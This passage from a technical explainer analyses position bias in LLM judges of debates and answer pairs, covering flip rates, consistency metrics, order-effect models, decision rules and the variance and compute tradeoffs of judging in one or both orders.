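The researcher cannot detect this from the verdicts. A judge with equal slot effects of 1.2 who found the wrong answer slightly more convincing, with θ = −0.2, would produce the same two probabilities. There are two measurements, q1 and q2, but three unknowns: the merit and how much the first slot helps each answer. More debates of the same kind would make q1 and q2 more precise but would not separate the three unknowns. The bias left after averaging always works against the same answer, so it acts like a content bias.

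For the bias to cancel, the arguments must stay the same in both orders, so that the two readings share the same θ. A careful presentation swap meets this condition, but a speaking-order swap can change θ because it gives the other side the chance to reply.

If the chance to reply helps the advocate of the correct answer as much as it helps the opponent, it acts like another slot effect and cancels when the log-odds are averaged. If it helps one of them more, half the difference remains, and it isn't obvious in advance which side that favors. Speaking second may help the correct side more because a false claim can be easy to refute once someone has made it. But it may help the wrong side more if its advocate uses the last word to raise a doubt that nobody can answer.

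Using different questions for the two orders breaks the condition more seriously. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, people judged debates about four detective stories. The first speaker defended the true culprit in two stories and an innocent suspect in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. If judges did better on the stories where the correct side spoke first, the reason could be the order or the stories themselves, and four stories are too few for such differences to even out. This problem matters less for the study's main question, because the researchers added their rhetorical manipulations to each side in turn within every story.

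The average must count q1 and q2 equally. If the correct answer comes first in 60% of the readings, the judge in the running example scores 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.636. This is slightly better than the unbiased judge's 0.622, so a small imbalance can hide both the slot bias and the loss of accuracy it causes. If the correct answer always comes first, the judge scores 0.881. Khan and colleagues swapped the answers partly to avoid inflating the accuracy of model judges in this way when comparing them with people.

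Missing verdicts can unbalance an experiment that began with equal numbers of each order. Suppose the judge gives no readable verdict in a third of the debates that put the correct answer second, and the researcher drops those readings. The correct answer then comes first in 60% of the remaining readings, and the accuracy is again 63.6%. *PRIMEAPE* measures position bias only on comparisons with valid verdicts in both orders. Dropping incomplete pairs restores the balance, although the remaining debates may no longer be typical.

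### A single random order gives the same average

When a coin toss picks a single order, each order has weight ½, so the expected accuracy is ½q1 + ½q2 = m, the same as for judging in both orders. In the running example, both methods give 57.5% on average. Liu and colleagues make the same point about comparisons of chatbot answers and note that the sensitivity falls equally under both methods.

In expectation, using a single random order therefore removes as much slot bias as averaging over both orders, and it restores no more of the lost accuracy. The two methods differ only in how much their results vary and how many judgments they need.

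The coin that decides the order must be fair and independent of the debate's content. Listing the answers in the order someone wrote them isn't random if people tend to write the correct answer first.

### Comparing debaters instead of answers

The same arithmetic applies to a role swap, except that the researcher averages D1's win rate over the two assignments of answers. If the average is above one half, Khan and colleagues call D1 more persuasive than D2, assuming that debaters perform equally well across all questions.

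Ignoring slot bias, suppose D1 is the better advocate by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, while a1 is easier to defend than a2 by 1.0. Now θ is the skill gap, because that is the quantity the researcher wants, and β is the answer's advantage.

When D1 defends a1, its log-odds of winning are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and it wins 80.2% of the time. When it defends a2, its log-odds are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and it wins 35.4% of the time. The first debate alone makes D1 look far stronger than D2, and the second alone makes it look weaker. The average is 57.8%, which correctly puts D1 slightly ahead. This is a little below the 59.9% D1 would win if both answers were equally easy to defend, for the same reason as before.

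Counted by answer, the same verdicts favor a1 80.2% of the time when D1 defends it and 64.6% when D2 does, or about 72% on average. The role swap removes a1's advantage from the ranking of the debaters, but a1 still wins most of the verdicts. That is desirable if a1 is easier to defend because it is true, but if it merely sounds plausible, the role swap doesn't correct for that.

a1's advantage may depend on who defends it. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, more persuasive debaters gained more from having the correct answer. The bias still cancels in log-odds if a debater's skill is defined as its average strength over the two answers, because the push towards a1's advocate in both debates is then the average of the two debaters' own advantages. Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately when defending correct and incorrect answers, which keeps the answer's advantage visible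 instead of averaging it away.

Averaging pulls win rates towards one half, so it also shrinks the Elo gaps calculated from them. A skill gap of 0.4 in log-odds corresponds to about 69 Elo points, but an averaged win rate of 57.8% gives a gap of only about 55. Any two debaters are still ranked correctly under this model. The shrinkage also varies between pairs. Cai and colleagues prove for slot effects that when judges compare three or more items with one another, there is generally no single set of scores that reproduces all the averaged win rates exactly. The closest fit may still be good, especially if the effects are small. Their proof also applies to an answer's advantage if the advantage enters the log-odds in the same way.

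Slot bias adds a third effect, so the outcome depends on which of the four cells the researcher combines. This table uses the same skill gap and answer advantage, with a slot bias of 1.5.

| Cell | D1 defends | D1's slot | D1's log-odds of winning | D1's probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | First | 2.9 | 0.948 |
| 2 | a1 | Second | −0.1 | 0.475 |
| 3 | a2 | Second | −2.1 | 0.109 |
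| 4 | a2 | First | 0.9 | 0.711 |

If D1 keeps the first slot in both debates (cells 1 and 4), it wins 82.9% on average, and most of its apparent superiority comes from the slot. If a1 keeps the first slot instead (cells 1 and 3), D1 wins 52.8%, barely on the correct side of one half, because a1's advantage and the slot favor the same side in each debate and hide most of the difference in skill. Averaging all four cells gives 56.1%.

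## Reading a pair of verdicts: measuring slot bias and reaching a decision

A researcher who has a debate judged in both slot orders gets two verdicts, each either A or B, so four results are possible. Suppose again that a1, the failing engine, is the correct answer in the captain debate. The judge reads a1 in slot A the first time and in slot B the second.

| Letters | Answers picked | Result |
|---|---|---|
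| A, then B | a1 both times | Consistent and right |
| B, then A | a2 both times | Consistent and wrong |
| A, then A | a1, then a2 | Flip towards the first slot |
| B, then B | a2, then a1 | Flip towards the second slot |

A supervisor who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell whether a consistent pair of verdicts is right or wrong, but can recognise both kinds of flip from the letters alone. Researchers can therefore measure slot bias even on questions that nobody can check. They need many debates, because a single flip may come from chance or from a steady lean towards one slot.

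### From flips to an estimate of d

The flip rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. The judge in the running example picks the correct answer 88.1% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% of the time when it comes second. If the two verdicts on a debate are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the share of debates with each pair of verdicts.

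| Result | Calculation | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 0.881 × 0.269 | 23.7% |
| Consistent and wrong | 0.119 × 0.731 | 8.7% |
| Flip towards the first slot | 0.881 × 0.731 | 64.4% |
| Flip towards the second slot | 0.119 × 0.269 | 3.2% |

The flip rate is 67.6%, with 64.4% of pairs flipping towards the first slot and 3.2% towards the second. These shares give an estimate of d, which is half of q1 − q2. Consistent pairs affect q1 and q2 equally, so they cancel out of the difference. A flip towards the first slot means that the judge was right only when the correct answer came first, so it adds to q1 alone. Likewise, a flip towards the second slot adds to q2 alone. The estimate of d is therefore (64.4 − 3.2)/2 = 30.6 percentage points. The same number comes from subtracting 50% from the judge's rate of picking the first slot across all readings, which is 80.6%.

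Flips in opposite directions both count toward the flip rate but cancel in d. The flip rate is therefore at least twice the size of d, and it can be high even when d is zero.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate measures for these two quantities. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. For a judge who must choose one of two answers, it is one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge who always picks the first slot, to 1, for a judge who always picks the second. A score of 0 means that the judge's flips favor the two slots equally often.

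Shi and colleagues calculate preference fairness from F, the number of flips towards the first slot, and S, the number towards the second. They multiply each count by its share of all flips and subtract, which gives S²/(F + S) − F²/(F + S) = S − F. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, which for a two-way choice means dividing by the number of pairs. Preference fairness is therefore −2d. The judge in the running example has a position consistency of 0.32 and a preference fairness of −0.61.

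Two judges from the study show why a researcher needs both measures. GPT-4-Turbo had a consistency of 0.75 and a fairness of 0.02 when comparing chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions. It flipped on a quarter of the pairs, about equally often in each direction. Claude 3 Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 and a fairness of 0.75 on a set of software development tasks, so nearly all of its flips went towards the second slot.

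### Random flips and steady ones

A judge may also flip because its verdicts are partly random. The three imaginary judges below have the same flip rate. "Reads carefully" here means the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

| What the judge does | Flip rate | First-slot picks | Changed verdicts when the order stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |
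| Picks the first slot in half the debates, reads the rest carefully | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| Picks the first slot in a quarter of the debates and the second slot in another quarter, reads the rest carefully | 50% | 50% | 0% |

To distinguish a judge that picks at random from one whose slot bias varies from debate to debate, the researcher has to repeat a reading in the same order. More readings average out random errors, but a judge whose bias is steady within a debate gives the same verdict every time it reads the same version.

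Suppose the judge reads each version of a debate at least twice, in fresh conversations. For a single debate, the probability of a flip is q1(1 − q2) + q2(1 − q1). The probability that two readings in the same order disagree is 2q1(1 − q1) with the correct answer first and 2q2(1 − q2) with it second, so the average is q1(1 − q1) + q2(1 − q2). Subtracting this average from the flip probability leaves

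(q1 − q2)² = 4d².

In the running example, two readings in the same order disagree 30.2% of the time on average. The flip rate is 37.4 percentage points higher, which is the square of 0.612, the difference between q1 and q2. Because the difference is squared, biases in opposite directions do not cancel when the researcher averages over debates. Subtracting the same-order disagreement rate from the flip rate therefore detects a judge who favours the first slot in some debates and the second slot in others.

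Shi and colleagues checked for randomness by having each judge read a sample of the comparisons three times at a temperature of 1. Their measure, repetition stability, is the average share of readings that gave the most common verdict. With two possible verdicts, three readings either all agree, for a score of 1, or split two to one, for a score of 2/3. In a split, two of the three possible pairs of readings disagree, so the expected rate of disagreement between two readings in the same order is twice the amount by which repetition stability falls below 1.

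On MT-Bench, GPT-4o and o1-mini both had a consistency of 0.76, so each flipped on 24% of pairs. GPT-4o had a stability of 1.00, so chance explains almost none of its flips. o1-mini had a stability of 0.90, which implies that about 20% of its verdicts would change between two readings in the same order. Most of its flips could therefore be random. Shi and colleagues conclude that capable judges' position bias is not due to chance, but their numbers support this much better for GPT-4o than for o1-mini. The comparison is rough because the stability figures come from a small part of the benchmark.

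Conversely, a judge can be repeatable without being sound. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same items repeatedly, the highest of the 16 models they tested for this. It also had the strongest slot bias in the study. These results are compatible, since a judge that always picks slot A would repeat its verdicts perfectly, though Norman and colleagues call the combination a paradox.

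Their repeated runs used a temperature of 0 with response caching turned off. Caching software stores a model's reply and returns it when the same request arrives again, so leaving it on may make the judge look more stable than it is. Even at temperature 0, a repeatable flip doesn't prove that the judge prefers a slot, because any small change to the prompt might tip the verdict in a very close debate. Better evidence is a pattern over many debates in which verdicts flip more often in one direction than the other.

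### Models with an order term

Paired-comparison models separate the merit of the arguments from the effect of the slot, which flip counts don't do. In the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, each item has a score, and the log-odds that a judge prefers item i to item j are i's score minus j's. Cai and colleagues add a slot effect b to the log-odds when i is shown first and subtract it when i is shown second, an extension they trace to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. For the two answers in a debate, this is the model from the previous section, with θ as the difference in scores and β as b. Each judge has its own b, which applies to every comparison that judge makes. A single verdict isn't enough to determine the log-odds, but b can be estimated by fitting the model to hundreds of verdicts together.

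We can't separate θ from β in a single debate using only one order. If the judge's log-odds are 2.0 with the correct answer first, θ could be 0.5 and β 1.5, or θ could be 2.0 and β zero. If the log-odds are −1.0 in the other order, half the sum of the two log-odds gives θ = 0.5, and half the difference gives β = 1.5.

Cai and colleagues prove that a researcher can sometimes measure order bias without showing the same pair in both orders. The comparisons have to connect all the items, and some of them must form a loop in which the order effects don't cancel. Suppose a judge sees answer x before y, y before z, and z before x. If x, y and z also stand for the answers' scores, and b is the effect of being shown first, then the log-odds that the first answer wins are x − y + b, y − z + b and z − x + b. The scores cancel when these are added, so the sum is 3b.

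Debates about separate questions don't form such loops, because an answer about the captain is never judged against an answer about another story. If each debate is judged in only one random order, a researcher can still estimate the average d from how often the judge picks the first slot, but can't work out θ for each debate without further assumptions.

*BayesJudge* extends the model to judges who can declare a tie. When A comes first, answer A's score is θ + β, answer B's is −θ − β, and a tie has its own score. In the reverse order, the sign of β changes. The tie score cancels out of the log-odds of A against B, so allowing ties doesn't disturb the estimate of the slot effect. Because β raises one answer's score and lowers the other's, it counts twice in the log-odds. The earlier estimates of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 therefore correspond to about −0.2, −1.1 and −4.7 on the scale of the running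 example.

These estimates may be too small. In a simulation with a known slot effect of 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40. The method starts by assuming that effects near zero are more likely, and it only approximates the full calculation. Either of these could pull the estimate of a strong effect towards zero.

The same work proves that no number of forced choices can show how often a judge sees a tie. A judge who picks a1 in 60% of readings and a2 in 40% might have a real preference every time, or might consider half the readings ties and prefer a1 in only 30% and a2 in 20%. Most debate experiments force a choice, so some of their flips may come from judges who would have declared a tie if they could.

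A single order term for each judge is also a strong assumption, because slot bias can vary by task. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second slot on MT-Bench (fairness 0.02) and towards the first slot on software tasks (fairness −0.13). A researcher who uses an order model should estimate the term separately for each kind of task.

### How large slot bias is now

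Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine companies in March and April 2026. The models judged pairs of answers, not debates. They ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning turned off in models that had it. The researchers report slot bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the share of A verdicts and one half. This distance equals the size of d if the judge never declares a tie.

The median was 0.045, so a typical judge picked its favoured slot about 54.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest value, 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B the highest, 0.192. Only one other model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, exceeded 0.10. A judge at 0.10 with 80% average accuracy would be right 90% of the time when the correct answer was in its favoured slot and 70% when it was in the other.

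As Norman and colleagues say, reasoning and frontier models have less slot bias on average, but the average doesn't reliably predict the bias of any particular model. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had 0.013.

A judge with a small average lean can still flip many verdicts. Among the 16 models that Norman and colleagues also tested for consistency, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. The slot can change the verdict more easily when the comparison is close, as the log-odds model predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, perhaps because its answers were easier for them to tell apart.

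*BayesJudge* includes counts for three models that compared news summaries in both orders at temperature 0. The main sample had 1,000 pairs. "Other changes" are mostly cases where a judge picked a summary in one order and declared a tie in the other.

| Judge | Flips towards the first slot | Flips towards the second slot | Other changes | All order-dependent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
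| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

Leaving out the other changes, these counts give a d of about −0.02 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.40 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041. The two experiments used different material and different prompts, so it is hard to know what caused the tenfold difference. But a researcher clearly can't assume that a model's slot bias in one study applies to another task.

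Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,120 pairs of answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* to show that judging in a single order is unsafe. Llama3-8B-Instruct's verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's on 25.3%. The paper calls these rates positional bias, but they also include random changes and changes between a preference and a tie. They don't show whether the judges favoured one slot, or which one.

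The full test set had 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question and 9,750 pairs in total. Some questions had answers from six models of very different ability, and others had six answers from a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent when the answers were closer in quality. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

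Feng and colleagues also ran two judges ten times each and found that the average inconsistency hardly changed. An average over thousands of coin tosses would hardly change either, so this doesn't prove that the individual verdicts were stable. But if a judge tossed coins on 9,750 pairs, the variance of its average across runs would be about 0.000026, and the variance for Qwen3-4B was 0.0000022, less than a tenth of that. If each run covered the whole test set, most of the inconsistencies must have recurred from run to run.

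| Study | What the judges read | How often a verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Answer pairs | 18% to 43% on MT-Bench |
| Feng and colleagues | Answer pairs | 25% to 76% for three models, including changes to and from a tie |
| Norman and colleagues | Answer pairs | Median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench |
| *BayesJudge* | Summary pairs | 14% to 91%, including changes to and from a tie |

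None of these judges read a debate. Debaters deliberately make the wrong answer look plausible, which should make the two sides harder to tell apart and lead to more flips. But they also quote evidence and point out errors, which may give the judge a better basis for its decision than position. The figures for answer pairs therefore don't show how often a current model would flip when judging debates.

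Khan and colleagues measured slot bias in debates, but with models that are now several generations old. They report that reversals in which GPT-4-Turbo was over 98% confident made up "25% of the total cases", but the total could mean either all reversed verdicts or all debates. If it means all debates, GPT-4-Turbo reversed itself in at least a quarter of them.

In the same experiments, human judges had about as much positional bias as GPT-4-Turbo, and more than GPT-4-Turbo when they saw only the question and the two answers. Feng and colleagues found that human verdicts on answer pairs were inconsistent up to 33% of the time on complex tasks. People who read the arguments may therefore rely less on position, but a researcher who replaces a model judge with people still has to control for order.

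### Turning two verdicts into a decision

When the two verdicts agree, the decision is easy. Researchers differ on what to do with a flip.

**Averaging the verdicts** gives half a point for each right verdict, so a flip earns half a point whichever slot it favours. The judge in the running example scores 0.237 + 0.676/2 = 0.575, which is m.

**Counting a flip as a tie** gives exactly the same score as averaging if a tie earns half a point. The half point matters because a researcher who gives credit only when the judge is right in both orders would report 23.7% for the same judge.

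In the log-odds model, a flip is equally likely whether a1 or a2 has the better arguments, so it isn't evidence for either answer and it makes sense to treat it as neutral. But a flip doesn't mean the debate was close. A judge with a slot bias of 3 flips 73% of the time even when θ is 2, where an unbiased judge would be right 88% of the time. Shi and colleagues accept that counting flips as ties is useful in practice, but point out that it doesn't make the judge less biased.

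The researcher can **abstain** on inconsistent pairs, either passing them to someone else or leaving them undecided, and accept only the consistent ones. This makes sense if a more careful judge is available for the difficult cases, but not if every question needs an answer.

**A third judgment**, from the same judge or another one, can settle the decision by majority. The order for this reading must be random. If it always puts the same answer first, the slot bias returns, and the judge in the running example is right 83% of the time when that answer is correct but 42% of the time when it is wrong.

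Even with a random order, the benefit of a third reading depends on how the judge errs. If the judge's verdicts on a debate are independent, a third reading raises accuracy from 57.5% to 62.5%. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same version, the third reading only repeats one of the first two, so the random order decides the result like a coin toss and accuracy stays at 57.5%. A different judge with no slot bias and the same θ of 0.5 would raise accuracy more, to 65.8%.

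Khan and colleagues pooled verdicts from up to six people on the same question, which raised accuracy on debates from 88% to 95–98%. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence worked best. The judges had read different transcripts of debates on the question, so some of the improvement may come from the additional debates rather than the additional judges.

Confidence is a less reliable guide with model judges than with human judges, so taking the more confident verdict is a poor way to settle a flip. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was generally overconfident, whereas their human judges' stated confidence roughly matched how often they were right.

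**Averaging the log-odds** picks the correct answer in every debate like the running example if the judge's exact probability in each order is known, whereas a single unbiased verdict would be right only 62.2% of the time. Averaging the probabilities gives the same answer, because their average, 0.575, is also above one half. Most of the benefit comes from knowing the probabilities, which reveal a weak preference that a single verdict often misses. When the probabilities are overconfident, averaging the log-odds can do worse than averaging the probabilities, for the reason given in the previous section.

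The next table compares the rules that use only verdicts, applied to the running example with independent readings.

| What happens after a flip | Debates decided | Right decisions among those |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, equivalent on average to half a point | 100% | 57.5% |
| Abstain | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Same judge reads again in a random order | 100% | 62.5% |
| Judge with no slot bias reads | 100% | 65.8% |

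### Why the consistent pairs look so accurate

Abstaining has the best accuracy in the table. A researcher who drops the flips discards 68% of the debates and reports 73% accuracy on the rest. The same judge is right in 57.5% of all its readings, and even without slot bias it would be right in only 62.2%.

Dropping flips changes which verdicts count but doesn't improve the judge's reading of any debate. A wrong pair survives only if the judge is wrong in both orders, which happens in 8.7% of debates in this example. The judge is right in both orders in 23.7%, so about 73% of the surviving pairs are right.

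The slot bias does not affect that 73%. The odds of being right twice instead of wrong twice are the product of the odds in the two orders. One order multiplies the odds by e^β and the other divides them by the same amount, so β cancels and the odds are e^(2θ). With θ = 0.5, the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73.1%. A stronger slot bias only reduces the number of pairs in which the two verdicts agree.

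| Slot bias, β | Consistent pairs | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Accuracy over all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 1.5 | 32.4% | 73.1% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 73.1% | 52.3% |

A researcher who reports only accuracy on consistent pairs would therefore see no difference between a judge without slot bias and one that almost always chooses by position.

The comparison gets worse when some debates are easier than others. Suppose half the debates have a θ of 0.5 and the other half a θ of 2. A judge with no slot bias is right in 75% of all its verdicts and 88% of its consistent pairs. A judge with a slot bias of 3 is right in only 58% of its verdicts but 91% of its consistent pairs. The biased judge appears better because its consistent pairs come mostly from the easy debates, where the arguments are strong enough to overcome the slot bias.

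This kind of selection also happens without any randomness. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same version, its two verdicts agree only when the difference in merit between the arguments outweighs the effect of the slot, so the debates that survive are the lopsided ones. Shi and colleagues likewise found that judges comparing two answers were more consistent when one was much better than the other. They calculated win rates from all the pairs, counting flips as ties, so that answers of similar quality weren't left out.

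For some judges, keeping only the consistent verdicts would leave very few pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 908 of the 1,000 summary pairs in *BayesJudge*, so any accuracy based on its consistent verdicts would rest on at most 92 pairs.

Accuracy on consistent pairs is still useful to someone who plans to abstain on the rest, as long as the share of debates kept is reported alongside it. However, agreement between the two orders does not guarantee a right answer. In the running example, 27% of the consistent pairs are wrong by chance alone, and a content bias can make the judge wrong in both orders, which swapping does not fix. A researcher can compare two judges more fairly by using only the debates on which both were consistent, although these debates will still be easier than average.

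## One random order or both orders: variance and computing cost

A researcher who only wants to know a judge's average accuracy doesn't need to see whether its verdicts flip when the order is swapped. A single random order already gives the right average, m, so a second reading is only worth running if it makes the result less noisy. How much it helps depends on how random the judge is, how much the debates differ and how much computing it takes to produce them.

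### From a fixed error to noise

If the correct answer always comes first, the measured accuracy is too high by d, or 30.6 points in the running example, no matter how many debates the researcher runs.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much a judge model's verdicts vary from run to run, always showed a reference answer first and the candidate answer second in its main comparisons. The paper acknowledges that a position preference "would not average out" and could shift the win rates. It tested swapping positions only on two models of clearly different ability, where a consistent preference for the better answers could have hidden the effect of position.

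Choosing each debate's order by coin toss removes the fixed error in expectation but adds random error. Over N debates with the same d, this random error has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of d/√N. In the running example, that is 3.1 points for 100 debates and 0.3 points for 10,000.

Randomizing therefore replaces an error that never shrinks with one that shrinks as debates are added. For a single debate, the expected squared distance from m is smaller with the fixed order (0.199) than with the random order (0.244). With two debates, it is already smaller with the random order, at 0.122 against 0.146.

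### The variance for one debate

With a single random order, the verdict is right with probability m, so its variance is m(1 − m), or 0.244 in the running example. About 0.09 of this is d², the variance from choosing the order at random. The other 0.15 comes from the judge, whose verdict is uncertain even when the order is known.

If the judge reads the debate twice, with a new coin toss and an independent verdict each time, averaging the two scores halves the variance to 0.122.

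With both-orders judging, there is no coin. The two verdicts have variances q1(1 − q1) and q2(1 − q2), and the variance of their average is a quarter of the sum. Since q1 = m + d and q2 = m − d, the sum is 2m(1 − m) − 2d², so the variance of the average is

(m(1 − m) − d²)/2.

| Method | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Single random order | m(1 − m) | 0.244 |
| Two readings, each in a random order | m(1 − m)/2 | 0.122 |
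| Both orders | (m(1 − m) − d²)/2 | 0.075 |

Two readings in random order put the correct answer in the same slot half the time, and the slot's effect then doesn't cancel. Judging both orders always puts the correct answer in each slot once, which accounts for the difference of d²/2 between the last two rows.

By the last formula, a stronger slot bias makes the result less variable for a given m. A judge that always picks the first slot scores exactly one half on every pair, with no variance, even though its choices don't depend on the arguments. So low variance only means that the researcher has measured m precisely.

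In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) obtain the same expression for the scatter of four votes, two in each order. In their example, a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time on average. Raising d from 0 to 0.4 cuts the scatter from 0.12 to 0.04. But the correct answer then wins a clear majority in only 36% of cases, down from 47.5%, because more cases end in a two-two tie.

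### Putting the correct answer first exactly half the time

Tossing a coin for each debate rarely puts the correct answer first in exactly half of them. Suppose a judge has a d of 0.15 on each of 47 questions, the number in Khan and colleagues' main human test. If the correct answer happens to come first in 28 of them, the judge's average rises by 0.15 × (28 − 19)/47, or 2.9 points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the shift caused by this chance imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.15/√47, or about 2.2 points.

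The researcher can balance the two orders without any additional judging by shuffling the questions, then putting the correct answer first in one half and second in the other. An odd number of questions, such as 47, leaves one over, which shifts the average by about 0.3 points.

Splitting the questions evenly between the two orders reduces the noise only slightly, because most of the noise in a 47-question experiment has other sources. If overall accuracy is 70%, the standard error (the standard deviation of the experiment's average) is 6.7 points with a single random order per question and 6.3 with an even split.

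Assigning exactly half the questions to each order also removes only the part of the slot's effect that all the questions share. If d varies between questions, those with a large d may still fall mostly into one order. With coin tosses, the order adds the mean of d², divided by the number of questions, to the variance. With exact halves, the variance of d replaces the mean of d² and is smaller by the square of the average d. If a judge favors the first slot on half the questions and the second slot equally strongly on the rest, the average d is zero, so exact halves have no advantage over coin tosses.

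*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to strict and lenient judges. Five model judges are assigned to answers in rotation, so each judge scores equally often and the differences in strictness cancel. The test items are shuffled first, in case the rotation lines up with a pattern in their original order. On MT-Bench with five judge calls per item, rotation gave 27% to 40% less variance than picking a judge at random for each call. The model ranked first differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of resampled experiments with rotation, 33% with random judges, and 51% when one randomly chosen judge scored everything. All three methods use the same number of calls.

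The researcher always knows which judge scored an answer, but can balance the slots by correctness only if the correct answers are known. This is easy in an experiment with known answers, and a model judge that starts each debate in a fresh conversation can't work out the pattern as a person might. A supervisor without the answers can put a1 first exactly half the time, but a1 is correct in some debates and a2 in others, so the correct answer can still appear in one slot more often. Judging both orders avoids this imbalance because each answer appears in each slot. For comparing debaters, putting each one first in exactly half the debates always works, because the researcher knows which debater is in which slot.

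### A fixed number of judge calls

Suppose the researcher can pay for 1,000 verdicts and has plenty of finished debates on different questions. The judge could read 1,000 debates once each, or 500 debates in both orders. The second plan gives a more precise score for each debate but covers only half as many.

Let M be the judge's overall accuracy, the average of m over all debates, and let V be the variance of m between debates. V is large when the judge is nearly always right on some debates and nearly always wrong on others.

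With one random order, each verdict is right with probability M, so the variance of the average over B calls is M(1 − M)/B.

With both orders, the score for a debate varies for two reasons. Its m differs from the overall average, which contributes V, and the two verdicts are themselves random, which contributes the average of (m(1 − m) − d²)/2. The average of m(1 − m) over debates is M(1 − M) − V. Adding the two parts gives

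V + (M(1 − M) − V − mean d²)/2 = (M(1 − M) + V − mean d²)/2.

Reading each debate in both orders limits the budget to B/2 debates, so the variance of the average is (M(1 − M) + V − mean d²)/B. The variance is M(1 − M)/B when the judge reads B debates once each in a random order. Reading half as many debates in both orders therefore lowers the variance only if the mean of d² is greater than V.

Having the judge read a debate in both orders removes the variance from picking one order at random, but the second reading reuses a debate that may be unusually easy or hard. The second reading reduces variance more than a new debate would if order matters a lot and the debates are much alike, but a new debate reduces it more if the debates differ a lot.

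The rule is stricter when the researcher reads each debate once, with exactly half in each order. This lowers the variance of the single readings to about (M(1 − M) − (average d)²)/B, so reading every debate in both orders is better only if the variance of d is greater than V. A judge with a strong but steady lean doesn't meet this condition, because the even split already cancels the lean without extra readings.

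Feng, Meng and colleagues prove a similar result for the wording of the judge's prompt. With four calls per item, they compare using two prompts in both orders with using four prompts once each, two in each order. Both designs cancel the average slot effect. Using four prompts gives lower variance exactly when verdicts vary more from prompt to prompt than the slot effect does. The choice made little practical difference in ten test settings, where the design they selected from earlier data came within 1.77 percentage points of the accuracy of either alternative.

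All of this assumes an unlimited supply of debates. Someone with only 47 suitable questions can't use spare judge calls on a 48th, so judging each debate in both orders reduces the variance whatever the values of V and d.

### When a debate costs more than a verdict

Producing a debate usually takes much more computation than judging it. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, each argument was the best of 16 drafts, so a debate with two debaters and three rounds required 96 drafts, each rated by another model. Judging the finished transcript again takes one more model call.

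For a less extreme example, suppose a debate takes 10 units of compute and a verdict takes 1. The judge's overall accuracy is 0.70, and the mean of d² is 0.04. The variance of m is 0.03, of which 0.02 comes from differences between questions and 0.01 from differences between transcripts on the same question. The slot's effect is the same for every transcript on a question.

The researcher wants the lowest variance for a given compute budget. Halving the compute per question allows twice as many questions, which halves the variance of the average, so the researcher can compare the two designs by multiplying each one's compute per question by its variance per question.

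| Method | Cost per question | Variance per question | Cost × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random order | 11 | 0.21 | 2.31 |
| One transcript, two random-order readings | 12 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| One transcript, both orders | 12 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Both orders, with a new debate for the second | 22 | 0.095 | 2.09 |

A single reading in a random order has a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Of this, 0.03 comes from differences between debates and 0.18 from the judge and the order. Averaging two readings of the same debate, each in a random order, halves the 0.18 to 0.09, so the total variance falls to 0.12. Using each order once also removes half of the mean d², or 0.02, which leaves 0.10. Running a new debate for the second order averages out the differences between transcripts too, which lowers the variance by another 0.005 but takes 10 more units of compute.

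For the same precision, judging each transcript in both orders takes about half as much computing as judging it once in a random order. Most of the saving comes from the second judgment. Judging again in a random order reduces the computing needed from 2.31 to 1.44, and using the opposite order instead reduces it further to 1.20.

More readings help if the judge's verdicts are independent. With three or four readings in each order, compute times variance falls to about 0.85. After that, most of the variance comes from differences between debates, so the compute is better used on new questions.

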